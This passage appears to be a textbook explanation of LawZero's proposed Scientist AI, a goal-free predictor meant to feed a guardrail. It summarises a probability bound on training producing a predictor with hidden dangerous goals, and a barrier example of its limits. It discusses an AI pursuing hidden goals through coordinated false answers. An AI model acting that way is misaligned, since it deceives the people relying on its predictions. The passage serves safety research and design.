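LawZero, a Montreal non-profit co-led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is working on a predictor that could supply the probabilities for a guardrail. The proposed system, called Scientist AI, estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes two main design choices. The training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the system learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training also never rewards the system for the consequences of its answers.

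Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They group possible predictors into bands with similar training losses. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C the largest factor by which training could increase that fraction. Then

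P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

If R were 10⁻¹² and C were 1,000, for example, the probability would be at most 10⁻⁹. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards such coordination. Experiments would have to support both assumptions.

The guarantee concerns hidden goals and is relative to the Bayesian posterior. Bengio and colleagues state that their theorems do not settle whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards. The argument also does not cover honest mistakes caused by a lack of data. If the Scientist AI learned about the barrier only from early closures, and its prior made jams very unlikely, it could honestly report that a late closure was safe. More computing power would bring its answer closer to the posterior, but only new evidence,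 such as a bearing test, would change the posterior.

*AI Safety* (2026) treats the Scientist AI as one component of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls. At the barrier, one such control could be a rule to close the gates early until the engineers have tested a late closure.
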